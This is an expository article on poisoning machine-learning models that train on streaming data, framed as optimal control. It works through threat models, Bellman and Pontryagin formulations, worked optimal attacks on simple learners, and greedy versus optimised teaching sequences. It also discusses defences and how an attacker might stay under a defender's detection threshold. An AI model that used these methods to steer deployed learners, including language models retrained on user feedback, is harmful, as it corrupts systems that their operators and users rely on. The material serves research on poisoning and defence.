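# Poisoning learners that train on streaming data: sequential attacks as optimal control

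## Learning from a stream, and what an attacker can do to it

A machine learning model is a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure fits to data. In the simplest case, an engineer collects a dataset, trains the model once and then uses it. Many systems instead keep training while in use, changing the model slightly with each new example or small batch of data. This is called online learning, and the system that does it is called the learner.

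Data poisoning means corrupting training data to change what a model learns. An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset acts once, before training starts (one-shot poisoning). If the learner trains on a stream, the attacker can act many times during training, and may see how the model responded before acting again (sequential poisoning). Optimal control is the branch of mathematics concerned with choosing a series of inputs to steer a changing system. In *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Zhu (2018) proposed it as the mathematical foundation for studying such attacks.

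### One step of learning

The usual update rule is online gradient descent. Take a spam filter that describes each message by a list of numbers x and holds a list of weights w. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. A positive score means spam (label y = +1) and a negative score means a legitimate message (y = −1). A loss function ℓ measures how badly the current weights fit a labelled message. When a message arrives, the filter moves its weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

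wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇ℓ(wₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, and η is the step size, which sets how far one example moves the model. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied learners of this type, with an extra term that keeps the weights small and a step size that typically shrinks over time. One of their loss functions is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y w·x)). Without the extra term, the update for that loss works out to

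wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η yₜxₜ / (1 + e^(yₜ wₜ·xₜ))

Suppose the weights are (0.4, −0.2), the step size is 0.1, and a message arrives with x = (1, 2), meaning one link and two exclamation marks. The score is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so the filter is undecided. If the label is spam, the denominator is 2 and the weights move by 0.05 × (1, 2) to (0.45, −0.10), which raises the message's score to 0.25. If an attacker flips the label, the weights move to (0.35, −0.30) and the score falls to −0.25.

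If the same message arrives twice, once with each label, the second step is slightly larger than the first, because the first step moved the score away from the second label. With the true label first and the flipped one second, the score ends at about −0.03, and the filter passes the message as legitimate. In the reverse order, the score ends at about +0.03, and the filter marks the message as spam. A learner that minimised the total loss over both examples at once would reach the same weights in either order. Wang and Chaudhuri describe this dependence on order as a basic difference from poisoning a fixed dataset. Because of it, an attacker has to decide when to act as well as what to change.

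The theory of online learning often allows an adversary to pick the data, but its guarantees do not rule out a successful poisoning attack. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), a textbook, traces this theory, online convex optimisation, back to Zinkevich. The guarantees bound the learner's regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Both totals are computed on the data that the learner actually received. If an attacker flips the labels, the best model for the flipped stream is itself a bad spam filter, so a learner can have very low regret while it learns exactly what the attacker wanted.

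### The averaging learner

A still simpler learner allows exact calculation. Its task is to estimate the mean of a stream of numbers, and its whole model is one number, θ. As Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, show, gradient descent on the squared distance between θ and each arriving data point z amounts to taking a weighted average of the two. Let the clean data have mean zero, and let an attacker add a change u to each point. The update is then

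θ ← (1−η)θ + η(z+u)

With η = 0.1, each step keeps nine tenths of the old model and takes one tenth from the new point. A single push of size u moves θ by 0.1u, and this effect fades to about 0.01u after 22 further clean steps. If the attacker repeats the push at every step, the effects accumulate. On average, θ reaches 0.52u after 7 steps and 0.90u after 22, and it settles at u. With no attacker and independent data points, θ varies around zero, and its variance is η/(2−η) times that of the data, or about a twentieth. A smaller step size reduces this variance and also makes the learner slower to steer.

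### Where such learners run

Recommendation systems are the clearest case of learning from a stream. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes a recommender that ByteDance built for online training because general-purpose software separated training from serving, which prevented models from learning from customers in real time. Updates within the hour have since become ordinary. *CS3* (2026) describes an update loop that often finishes in about 30 minutes and calls the approach widely adopted in industry. According to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), Yandex Music puts new weights into production every 10 minutes, and the median delay between a listening event and a model that has learned from it is 45 minutes. *TAGR* (2026) describes a continually trained model in the live-stream advertising system of Kuaishou, a video platform that serves more than 400 million people a day.

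These systems train on users' plays, skips, clicks and likes, so anyone with an account can produce training data. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a business or political group that feeds fake likes, shares and comments to a social network so that certain users see more of its content. Knowing how quickly a model updates is not enough to tell how far a few hundred accounts could move it when it learns from hundreds of millions.

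Security filters have a longer history as targets. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces the first poisoning attacks to this field, with one in 2006 on the automatic generation of signatures for computer worms and one in 2008 on spam filters. Attackers have reason to send traffic to such systems even when they aren't trying to poison them. *WAPP* (2026) examines a web firewall that derives its rules from live traffic, so malicious requests that get into the training data can affect the rules. *Online AutoML* (2026) tests streaming learners for networks of connected devices against flipped labels and injected noise.

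Language models mostly learn from fixed datasets, but Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its suggestion model on which suggestions programmers accept or reject. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and that one round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. They call the practice unusual. The company later extended the practice to its coding agent, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report new versions as often as every five hours, each tested before release and released only if it passes.

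### How threat models differ

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Papers on sequential poisoning often differ on all three, so two results about "an online attacker" may apply to quite different attackers.

A white-box attacker knows the learner's update rule, model and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the system's public interface reveals, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and white-box analysis a way to test a system against the worst case. Much of the work on streams nonetheless assumes a white-box attacker. Wang and Chaudhuri justify this by arguing that secrecy is a poor defence and that attackers can often reverse-engineer a system's parameters. Bose and colleagues leave their attacker's knowledge unrestricted because they want guarantees that hold against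 anyone. That reasoning is sound for a defence, but a successful white-box attack is weaker evidence of danger, because it shows something closer to the most a real intruder could do. According to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), an attacker without inside knowledge typically trains a stand-in model and hopes that the attack also works on the real one.

With a stream, unlike a fixed dataset, it matters how much the attacker knows about future data. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker is clairvoyant, meaning that it knows the entire stream in advance, including its order. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, assume that the attacker knows the update rule, the starting model and the data so far, but not the future data or the distribution that generates them. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, regard clairvoyance as unrealistic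 and use it only as an upper bound on performance.

An adaptive attacker chooses each alteration after seeing how the learner responded to the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that this adaptivity makes sequential poisoning potentially more severe than one-shot poisoning. But watching the learner helps only if the attacker cannot already predict its responses. An attacker who knows every future data point and the exact update rule can compute all the responses beforehand.

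Attackers also differ in their access to the data, with some altering existing data points and others inserting new ones. For a stored dataset, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) treats insertion as the more realistic assumption, since altering stored data requires a break-in, whereas anyone can publish a web page that a data collector may later copy. On a stream, the two are closer in realism. Zhang and colleagues note that in online commerce, user-generated data are relatively easy to manipulate before they reach the learner.

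There are several ways to limit how much the attacker may do:

- Wang and Chaudhuri allow arbitrary changes to at most K examples, within the bounds of a filter that confines every feature to a fixed range.
- Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change every point, at a price that grows with the size of the change.
- In Bose and colleagues' model, each arriving point is the attacker's with a fixed small probability.
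- *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) deals with learners that take on one task after another, and limits both the number of poisoned tasks and the average size of the change in each.

These limits favour different attacks. An attacker limited to K changes has good reason to make each one as large as the filter permits, while one limited by the total size of its changes may prefer to make a small change at every step. A defence that looks for outliers might catch the large changes but miss the small ones.

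The attacker may also control only one part of an example. Margiotta and colleagues study an attacker who changes only the labels, moving each one along the line between its true value and the value the attacker wants the model to predict. This takes less computation than finding the right change to thousands of pixels. In clean-label attacks, the attacker changes the features but has no control over the label. Some learners receive no labels and instead try actions and get numerical rewards. Zhu describes an attacker who changes each reward before it reaches such a learner.

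Zhang and colleagues list three goals an attacker may have: to drive the learner to a particular target model, to push it away from a good model in whatever direction is easiest, or to plant a fault that shows only on chosen inputs. Each goal can be combined with either of two time frames that Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish. In a final-model attack, which they call semi-online, only the model at the end of the stream counts, as when a company trains in a single pass over the data and then ships the result. In a whole-stream attack, which they call fully-online, the model at every step counts, as with a tool that predicts share prices all day while it learns. For the averaging learner with a constant step size, an early push has mostly faded by the end of the stream, so it has almost no effect in a final-model attack, but in a whole-stream attack the damage it does to every model in between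 also counts.

### What a control problem is

Heating a room is a control problem. Let x be the room's temperature in degrees Celsius, with freezing weather (0°) outside. Each hour the room loses a tenth of its warmth and the heater adds u degrees, so that

x ← 0.9x + u

The temperature is the state, which is everything about the present that affects what happens next. The heat is the input, which somebody chooses. The equation is the dynamics, the rule that turns the present state and input into the next state. Holding the room at 20° takes an input of 2 degrees an hour.

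What counts as good heating depends on the costs. A running cost falls due at every step, for instance the fuel burned that hour plus a penalty for discomfort. A terminal cost falls due once, at the end. If guests arrive at eight and the house is empty until then, the only temperature that matters is the one at eight, and heating at ten in the morning is wasteful: a degree added ten hours early has shrunk to about a third of a degree. In the notation that Zhu uses, with small changes, the problem is to choose the inputs that minimise

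G(xₙ) + Σ g(xₜ, uₜ), where xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

Here f is the dynamics, g is the running cost, G is the terminal cost and n is the number of steps. If the dynamics are partly random, for example because of weather, the planner minimises the expected total cost.

The heating can run on a timer, which follows a schedule fixed in advance, or on a thermostat, which follows a policy. A policy is a rule that gives an input for every state, such as "below 19°, switch on". If the forecast is perfect and the dynamics are known exactly, a well-set timer does as well as any thermostat. But only the thermostat responds when somebody leaves a window open.

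The equation for the room's temperature has the same form as the averaging learner's. The room loses heat in the same way that the model gradually loses the influence of old data. In a poisoning attack, the learner corresponds to the room and the attacker to someone adjusting the heater.

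## Writing poisoning as a control problem

Zhu formulates poisoning as a control problem in which the state is the learner's current model, w. The input at step t is the training item (xₜ, yₜ) that the learner receives, and the dynamics are the learner's update rule, such as one step of online gradient descent.

Control theorists write x for the state, such as the room's temperature, while machine learning researchers write x for a data point. From here on, x is a data point.

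The running cost measures the attacker's effort, for example how far each item differs from the clean item it replaces. It can also be 1 for every item, so that the attacker wants the shortest sequence that works. The terminal cost measures how far the attack falls short of its goal, so a low value means that it succeeded. Zhu gives several options for the terminal cost. It can be infinite unless the final model equals the target model exactly, or it can grow with the distance between the two. It can also depend on a single prediction. For example, an advertiser attacking the spam filter might set the cost to zero if the final model gives a particular advert a score safely below zero, and to infinity otherwise.

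With effort in the running cost and harm in the terminal cost, this formulation describes a final-model attack. For a whole-stream attack, the harm term goes in the running cost instead.

| Control term | Sequential poisoning | One-shot poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| State | Current model | Model after training |
| Input | One training item | The whole training set |
| Dynamics | One update | The whole training procedure |
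| Running cost | Effort spent on the item | Distance from the clean dataset |
| Terminal cost | Failure to do harm | Failure to do harm |
| Number of steps | One per item | One |

### One-shot poisoning as a single step

The right-hand column of the table has only one step, which Zhu calls a degenerate control problem. For many learners, training means finding the weights with the lowest total loss, often with a penalty on large weights:

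w₁ = the w that minimises Σ ℓ(w, xᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ‖w‖²

The attacker therefore has to solve a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem, the choice of dataset, contains another, the learner's training. This takes a lot of computation because, in principle, the attacker must train the learner to completion to evaluate each candidate dataset. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, described such problems as NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

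Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, replaced the inner problem with equations that its solution must satisfy. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, use the same idea. Their attacker adds a few points with fixed labels and chooses the points' features to maximise the trained model's loss on the clean data. Because the learner penalises large weights, exactly one model minimises its loss, and it is the model at which the gradient is zero. Replacing the learner's minimisation with this zero-gradient condition leaves a single optimisation over the added points and the weights together. That problem is still hard, because the gradient equation multiplies the attacker's features by the learner's weights. In tests on eight datasets, a further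 reformulation gave much tighter limits on how effective any attack could be, but proving that a given attack was the best possible remained difficult.

An online learner's update rule gives the next model by a formula, so it needs no inner optimisation. The attacker faces a long chain of these updates, and each choice the attacker makes affects every later model. Control theorists have studied such chains for decades, but Zhu warns that control theory may have few methods for the single-step case.

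Some attacks fall in between. Suppose an attacker poisons a stored file that the learner then reads once, in a known order. The learner takes many steps, but the attacker chooses all the inputs in advance. As Margiotta and colleagues point out, a clairvoyant attacker's problem on a live stream is in effect also offline.

### Poisoning as a Markov decision process

An attacker who does not know the future data needs a policy that responds to the data as it arrives. Zhang and colleagues model this problem as a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated decisions under uncertainty, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

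The state is the pair (θ, z), where θ is the learner's model and z is the clean data point that has just arrived. The point belongs in the state because the attacker sees it before acting. The action a is the data point that the attacker passes on to the learner, so a = z means leaving the data alone. The attacker cannot go back and change earlier points. The learner then updates and a new clean point arrives:

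θ′ = f(θ, a), with z′ drawn from P

Here P is the distribution of the clean data. All the randomness is in z′, which the attacker cannot influence. This assumption is restrictive for a recommender, because users react to what it shows them, so a poisoned model would also change the clean data.

Each step has a running cost:

g(θ, z, a) = λ · harm(θ) + perturbation(z, a)

The perturbation cost might be the distance between z and a. The attacker chooses the weight λ, and a larger λ means that harm matters more relative to effort. The harm cost can take many forms, and the 2019 preprint of the paper gives one for each of the attacker's three goals:

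- For a target model θ†, it is the distance from θ to θ†.
- For escape from a good model, it is minus the distance from θ to that model.
- For a planted fault, it is the learner's loss on the chosen examples, labelled as the attacker wants. A high loss means that the learner has not yet picked up the fault.

With the second goal, the problem may have no solution. For example, if the averaging learner's clean data has mean zero and the attacker applies a constant push u, θ settles at u. If both costs are quadratic, the cost per step is −λu² + u². When λ > 1, this keeps falling as u grows, so there is no best attack unless the data are bounded. If harm is measured by distance instead of squared distance, the cost is −λ|u| + u², which is lowest when |u| = λ/2.

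The stream has no fixed end in this formulation. The attacker multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and looks for the policy with the lowest expected total. Zhang and colleagues use γ = 0.99 in their experiments, so a cost 69 steps ahead counts half as much as an immediate one. Bose and colleagues use no discount, and their attacker maximises the average harm over an endless stream.

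Let V(θ, z) be the lowest expected total cost that any policy can achieve from the state (θ, z). It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(θ, z) = min over a of { g(θ, z, a) + γ E[V(f(θ, a), z′)] }

In words, the lowest total cost from the current state is the cost of this step plus the discounted lowest total cost from the next state, averaged over the next clean point (E denotes the average). The present model θ is already fixed when the attacker acts, so at this step the action affects only the perturbation cost. An attacker who cared only about this step would therefore never alter anything. Every alteration raises the perturbation cost now to reduce the harm cost later. Computing the average exactly requires knowing P, which a realistic attacker has to estimate from the data seen so far.

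### A case worked by hand

The averaging learner is simple enough to solve on paper. Its update is θ ← (1−η)θ + η(z+u), and the clean data have mean zero. Let the target model be 1, and let the cost at each step be

λ(θ−1)² + u²

Suppose first that the attacker adds the same u to every point, does not discount, and cares about the long-run cost per step. Random variation in the clean data adds the same amount to the cost whatever the value of u, so it can be left out. The model settles at θ = u, and the cost per step becomes λ(u−1)² + u². The slope of this expression is 2λ(u−1) + 2u, which is zero when

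u = θ = λ/(1+λ)

For λ = 10 the model settles at 0.909. The cost per step is also 0.909, compared with 10 for no attack and 1 for pushing the model all the way to the target. The attacker stops short because near the target a little more harm gains it almost nothing, while each extra push still takes substantial effort.

Without random variation, no varying attack does better in the long run than a constant one. Over a long stream, the average of θ equals the average of u, and since both costs are squares, any variation around those averages adds to the costs.

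The step size η does not appear in the answer because a slow learner responds less to each push but retains the effect for longer. Suppose the model has settled and the attacker makes one push larger by a tiny amount δ. The extra effort adds 2uδ to the objective the attacker minimizes. The model rises by ηδ at the next step, by (1−η)ηδ at the one after, and so on, for a total of δ however small η is. Each unit of rise lowers the objective by 2λ(1−θ), so the two effects cancel when u = λ(1−θ), which gives the same optimum as before.

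Discounting changes this because the gains from a slow learner come late. After discounting, the rises total only γη/(1−γ(1−η)) times δ. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 10, the model settles at 0.901 for η = 0.1 and at 0.833 for η = 0.01, so a small step size somewhat reduces how far an impatient attacker moves the model.

Margiotta and colleagues derive the equivalent result for an attacker who changes labels. For a linear learner that trains on very large batches, they find that the best attack moves the model a fraction 1/(1+C) of the way to the target, where C is the weight on the perturbation penalty. Setting C = 1/λ makes this fraction λ/(1+λ). Their derivation assumes that long-run terms dominate the attacker's total objective, so discounting hardly matters.

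A constant push is the best timer, but a policy can do better at the start and in response to chance. Because the update is linear and the costs are quadratic, the best undiscounted policy also has an exact form. For η = 0.1 and λ = 10 it is approximately

u = 2.67 − 1.94θ − 0.22z

If the model starts clean at θ = 0 and z is at its mean of zero, the first push is 2.67, almost three times the long-run value. The pushes then shrink as the model approaches 0.909. Because of the last term, the attacker can push less when a clean point lies on the target's side. If the clean data have variance 1, the long-run cost per step is about 1.12 under this policy and 1.44 under the constant push.

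### What the control view offers

Writing attacks as control problems gives them a common language. Zhu uses the same terms for altering an image shown to a trained model (the image is the state and the pixel changes are the control input) and for manipulating the rewards of a learner that acts by trial and error. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply this approach to machines that combine several trained models. In their example, an attacker wants a self-driving car to stop, but can only sometimes fool the models in use at a given moment. The attacker solves a Markov decision process to decide whether to push the car from keeping its lane into braking or into parking. The better choice depends on how easily the attacker could fool the models that the car would use next, even if those models play no part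 in keeping the lane. The work is at an early stage, but it shows that choosing the best attack for a single step may make later steps harder.

The control view also lets attackers, and defenders testing a system, use existing solution methods. If they know the learner's update rule, they can use dynamic programming, which is based on the Bellman equation, or Pontryagin's minimum principle, which gives conditions that the best sequence of inputs must satisfy. If they don't know the rule but can probe the learner, they can use reinforcement learning to find a good policy by trial and error.

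Zhu also suggests limiting how controllable the learner is as a general defence. In control theory, a system is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other. The averaging learner is controllable in a single step if the attacker may add any number to the data. With η = 0.1, a push of 10 takes it from 0 to 1. Cutting η to 0.01 raises the necessary push to 100, but an attacker can still get there over many steps with a push of 1 at each. A filter that keeps every push below 0.5 is a firmer limit, since the model's long-run average then stays below 0.5 however long the attack lasts.

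Changing the update rule can also limit the attacker. Bose and colleagues describe a version of this learner with a penalty of strength σ on large values of θ. Under a constant push u, the learner settles at u/(1+σ) instead of u. If the clean data had a mean other than zero, the penalty would shrink the learner's estimate of that mean by the same factor. Bose and colleagues therefore choose the learner's settings by weighing its loss on clean data against an upper bound on the harm any adaptive attacker could do.

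### Where it falls short

An attack written as a control problem can still be hard to solve. Zhu concedes that most learners have highly nonlinear dynamics, which rules out exact solutions like the one above. The state can also be enormous, since it includes every model parameter. Even for a two-layer network, Margiotta and colleagues had to restrict their reinforcement learning attacker to the weights of the output layer. An attacker without inside knowledge may also not know the update rule, and probing a live learner means feeding it data that its operators may notice.

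Another limitation is that the total cost must be a sum of the costs at each step. Zhu raises this for attacks that alter a test item in several stages. It also matters for poisoning, because the risk of detection may not be such a sum. Suppose the clean data have a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker adds 0.909 to each point. No single point looks unusual. But the average of 100 clean points has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the attack shifts that average by about nine standard deviations, and anyone who checks it will see the attack at once. Summing the squared changes to each point does not account for this. The attacker can include the defender's running average in the state and add a cost for coming close to the alarm threshold, but this makes the state larger and requires knowing which statistic the defender watches.

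Finally, this formulation assumes that the learner never changes its update rule. Zhu acknowledges that the approach largely leaves out game theory, which studies opponents who respond to each other. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (2024) adds a data collector who responds to the attacker by discarding extreme values. It models the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) treats federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model, and notes that when the attacker follows a fixed strategy, the game reduces to a Markov decision process for the defender. Zhang and colleagues reverse this, with a fixed learner and an attacker who plans. If the operators tighten a filter or lower the step size halfway through, the attacker's policy will have been optimized for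 the learner as it was before the change.

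## The shortest training sequence that reaches a chosen model

The best attack on the averaging learner stopped short of its target because the effort of going the rest of the way outweighed the gain. Suppose instead that someone may feed a learner any examples within fixed bounds, each example takes the same effort, and the learner must reach the target exactly. The task is then to find the shortest sequence that works. This is a problem in machine teaching, the study of how to choose training data that give a learner a particular model, where the person who chooses the data is called the teacher. *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (Lessard, Zhang and Zhu, 2018; published 2019) treats it as a minimum-time control problem, like driving a car between two points as fast as possible.

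### A model that shrinks fast and grows slowly

Their learner predicts a number y by the score w·x and takes a gradient step on half the squared error:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η(yₜ − wₜ·xₜ)xₜ

The teacher knows the rule, the starting model w₀ and the target w*. At each step it may pick any example whose features have length ‖x‖ ≤ R and whose label satisfies |y| ≤ L. It aims to reach w_T = w* in the fewest steps T.

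The bound on the label makes the problem hard. Without it, one example would always be enough to reach the target. To move the learner from (0, 1) to (1, 0) with η = 0.01, the teacher could choose a unit vector x pointing from the first model to the second and give it a label of about 141.

When η is small, the model moves almost continuously, with velocity

ẇ = (y − w·x)x

where one unit of time stands for 1/η steps. The features x appear twice, once in the error and once in the direction of movement, so the dynamics are nonlinear. Take a model with a single positive weight w, and set both bounds to 1. The example x = −1, y = 1 shrinks the weight at speed 1 + w. To make it grow, the teacher needs a positive x, but a large weight already predicts more than 1 on a large x, and the learner would correct it downwards. Once w exceeds ½, the best choice is x = 1/(2w), which gives a speed of only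 1/(4w). At w = 2 the weight can shrink at speed 3 and grow at speed ⅛.

The same limit holds with any number of weights. The squared length of w changes at the rate 2(y − w·x)(w·x), which is never more than L²/2. With both bounds at 1 and η = 0.01, the squared length grows by at most about 0.005 per step.

### The Pontryagin principle

Let V(w) be the shortest time in which the teacher can get from the model w to the target. The Pontryagin principle works with a second vector, the co-state p, that travels along the path with the model. On a shortest path, p equals the gradient of V wherever V has one, so it measures how the remaining time would change if the model shifted slightly. The principle sets four conditions:

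1. The Hamiltonian combines the rate at which the remaining time changes with the time that passes: H = p·ẇ + 1 = (y − w·x)(p·x) + 1.
2. The model follows its own dynamics, and the co-state follows ṗ = −∂H/∂w, which here is ṗ = (p·x)x.
3. At every instant, the example (x, y) minimises H over all the examples that the bounds allow.
4. H is zero all along the path. In other words, p·ẇ = −1, so each unit of time spent shortens the remaining journey by exactly one unit.

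The third condition replaces the choice of a whole sequence with a separate small problem at each instant, because p contains all the necessary information about the future. But p(0) is unknown. In the shooting method, a solver guesses p(0), runs the equations forward and adjusts the guess until the model reaches the target.

A path can meet all four conditions without being optimal, because the proof only assumes that a path is optimal and derives what must then be true of it. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) compares this to deriving the conditions that hold at a local minimum. A zero derivative is one such condition, and it also holds at points that are not the lowest. Lessard and colleagues found two paths from (−2, 1) to (1, 0) that meet all four conditions, one taking 2.58 units of time and the other 3.26. At η = 0.01, the slower path uses about 68 more examples.

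The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation avoids this problem. It is the continuous-time version of the Bellman equation, and for this task it reads

min over (x, y) of { ∇V(w)·ẇ } + 1 = 0 for every w, with V(w*) = 0

Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation identifies the true optimum and gives a policy. But it requires finding the value function V for all possible models at once, and V may have kinks where it has no gradient. Pontryagin's conditions are much easier to solve because they concern a single path, but they give a fixed schedule for that path only.

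### What the shortest paths look like

The best label is always L or −L because H is linear in the label, so this part of the solution follows from the conditions without running a solver. Flipping the signs of both x and y leaves the update unchanged, so a teacher who can choose the features freely loses nothing by using the label L throughout. This holds for single steps as well as in continuous time. For example, if w·x = 0 and L = 1, the label ½ has the same effect as the label 1 with a feature vector half as long.

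At least one shortest path also lies in a plane through the origin that contains both w₀ and w*, so a solver can work with two coordinates even though the model may have thousands of weights. In the general case, this is because any part of x that points out of the plane of w and p has no effect on H and uses up length that the teacher could use inside the plane. The argument relies on a bound that treats all directions alike, so the result may not hold for a filter that limits each feature separately, like the one in Wang and Chaudhuri's attacks.

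Lessard and colleagues sort the possible situations into five regimes, according to how w and p lie relative to each other.

| Position of w and p | What the model does | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Shrinks straight towards the origin | The model reaches the origin |
| w at the origin | Leaves in the direction opposite to p | Growth from a short model |
| Opposite directions, w no longer than L/(2R) | Grows in a straight line, driven by examples of full length | Growth beyond L/(2R) |
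| Opposite directions, w longer than L/(2R) | Grows at the maximum rate and may turn as it grows | Nothing else, until the path ends |
| Not on one line | Turns, driven by examples of full length | Nothing else, until the path ends |

A shortest path therefore either turns the whole way or follows the chain in through the origin and out again, possibly joining it partway. While a long model grows at the maximum rate, all examples x with w·x = L/2 are equally good.

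### The greedy teacher and what it costs

The best earlier method came from Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, who gave an attacker feeding fake clicks to a recommender as one motivation. Their teacher picks whichever example brings the next model closest to the target. Writing g for the gradient of the loss on an example, they split the new squared distance into three parts:

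‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² = ‖wₜ − w*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η(wₜ − w*)·g

They call ‖g‖² the difficulty of the example and (wₜ − w*)·g its usefulness. The teacher selects for low difficulty and high usefulness, and difficulty matters less as the step size shrinks. In their tests on handwritten digits, the teacher chose easy images first and harder ones later. The learner improved faster than one that trained on the same selected examples in random order, so the order helped.

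Liu and colleagues proved that, under a condition that squared error can satisfy, this teacher is never slower than one who picks examples at random. For suitable losses and a wide enough choice of examples, the number of examples needed to get within distance ε of the target grows only with log(1/ε). But their regression results allow labels of any size, and they acknowledge that their teachers are "not necessarily optimal". A teacher choosing from n examples at each of T steps has nᵀ possible sequences, far too many to search.

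Lessard and colleagues measured the gap by comparing the greedy teacher with an optimised sequence and with a simple heuristic that always moves the model straight towards the target, as far as the bounds allow. The target was (1, 0), both bounds were 1 and η was 0.01.

| Start | Optimised | Straight line | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 151 | 172 | 219 |
| (0, 2.5) | 153 | 166 | 241 |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | 259 | 305 | 310 |

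The greedy teacher makes fast progress at first, but it brings the model to the horizontal axis too close to the origin. From there the model can reach the target only by growing in norm, which is the slowest way for it to move.

The gap between the methods is much wider on larger models. Between (0, 1) and (2, 0) the three methods took 148, 161 and 233 steps. Between (0, 8) and (16, 0) they took 346, 2,849 and 10,581. The paper gives the shorter model as the start, but this appears to be a slip, because growing from length 8 to length 16 adds 192 to the squared length, which at 0.005 per step takes about 38,000 steps. The counts fit a start at the longer model. By a rough calculation, the greedy teacher then cuts the model to a length of about 3.3 by the time the model points the right way, and has to lengthen it again to 8. Raising the squared length from 11 to 64 takes about 10,600 steps,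 close to the reported count. The optimised sequence turns the model as it shrinks, so that it reaches the right length and direction together.

At least for the larger tasks, this gap grows roughly with the square of the distance, rather than exponentially as Lessard and colleagues describe it. The greedy count roughly quadruples each time the distances double, so looking only one step ahead still makes the training sequence much longer.

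Finding the optimum takes more computing. The exact solver checks whether any sequence of length T reaches the target and searches for the smallest T that works. With η = 0.02, it took at most 0.63 seconds on a laptop for each of the three starts in the table. With η = 0.001, the sequences had between 1,499 and 2,570 examples, and the solver took from 53 seconds to more than five minutes. A second solver works on the continuous problem and took 2 to 4 seconds regardless of the step size. Dividing its travel times of 1.52, 1.53 and 2.59 by η = 0.01 gives 152, 153 and 259 steps, almost exactly the optimised counts. It therefore gives a quick estimate of how many examples a target requires, but converting its continuous schedule into actual examples is not straightforward.

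### Teaching with less control, and teaching larger models

Later work studied teachers with less power. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) covers a teacher who cannot see the learner's weights and must query the learner instead. Such a teacher can often keep the log(1/ε) speed, even counting the queries. The guarantee fails when the learner's answers do not determine its underlying score and the teacher can only rescale examples from a fixed pool. *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves that teaching can still be exponentially fast when inputs arrive at random and the teacher chooses only the labels. This setting is closer to that of an attacker who can alter labels but not features. *Controlled Descent Training* (2023) also treats label changes as the control input and studies which models they can reach. Standard linear control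 theory is enough to determine this when the loss is quadratic and the training dynamics stay local.

Exact optimisation does not extend easily to long sequences or large networks. *Learning to Read through Machine Teaching* (2020) replaces the choice of each example with a distribution over examples that changes during training, then draws several sequences from it and keeps the best. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (Mignacco and Mori, 2025) instead tracks a few summary numbers, such as the length of the weights and their overlap with the true model. With random data in very many dimensions, these numbers follow predictable equations to which Pontryagin's principle applies. At a constant step size, the best order in one of their models was easy, then hard, then easy again, which beat both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy. When Mignacco and Mori also optimised the step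 size, easy-to-hard became best in every setting they tried.

*Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (Cui, Mignacco and Mori, 2026) used the same reduction for a learner with a labelling budget. A greedy rule used up the budget before the end of the stream, while a schedule planned over the whole stream was selective from the beginning and finished with a lower error. The optimisation is not guaranteed to find the best schedule either.

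The largest application so far is to language models. In *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024) train a small stand-in model, compute the co-state backwards from the end of training, and score each text by how well its gradient lines up with the co-state. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected texts learned about twice as fast. They approximate heavily to reduce the computation, so the selection is not provably optimal. They minimise the model's loss on a set of good answers. An attacker could replace that loss with an objective that rewards harm, though Gu and colleagues did not test this.

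### What an attacker lacks

Zhang's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking*, which includes the minimum-time work, describes the teacher as an omnipotent attacker who bypasses the environment and supplies all the data. Zhang concedes that this assumption is strong and makes defence hopeless. A real attacker usually shares the stream with honest users, whose examples move the model in other directions between alterations. A real attacker also has a reason to stay close to the clean data. The optimised teacher instead uses examples of the maximum permitted length throughout and can give them all the same extreme label, a pattern that a defender could notice with little or no statistical analysis.

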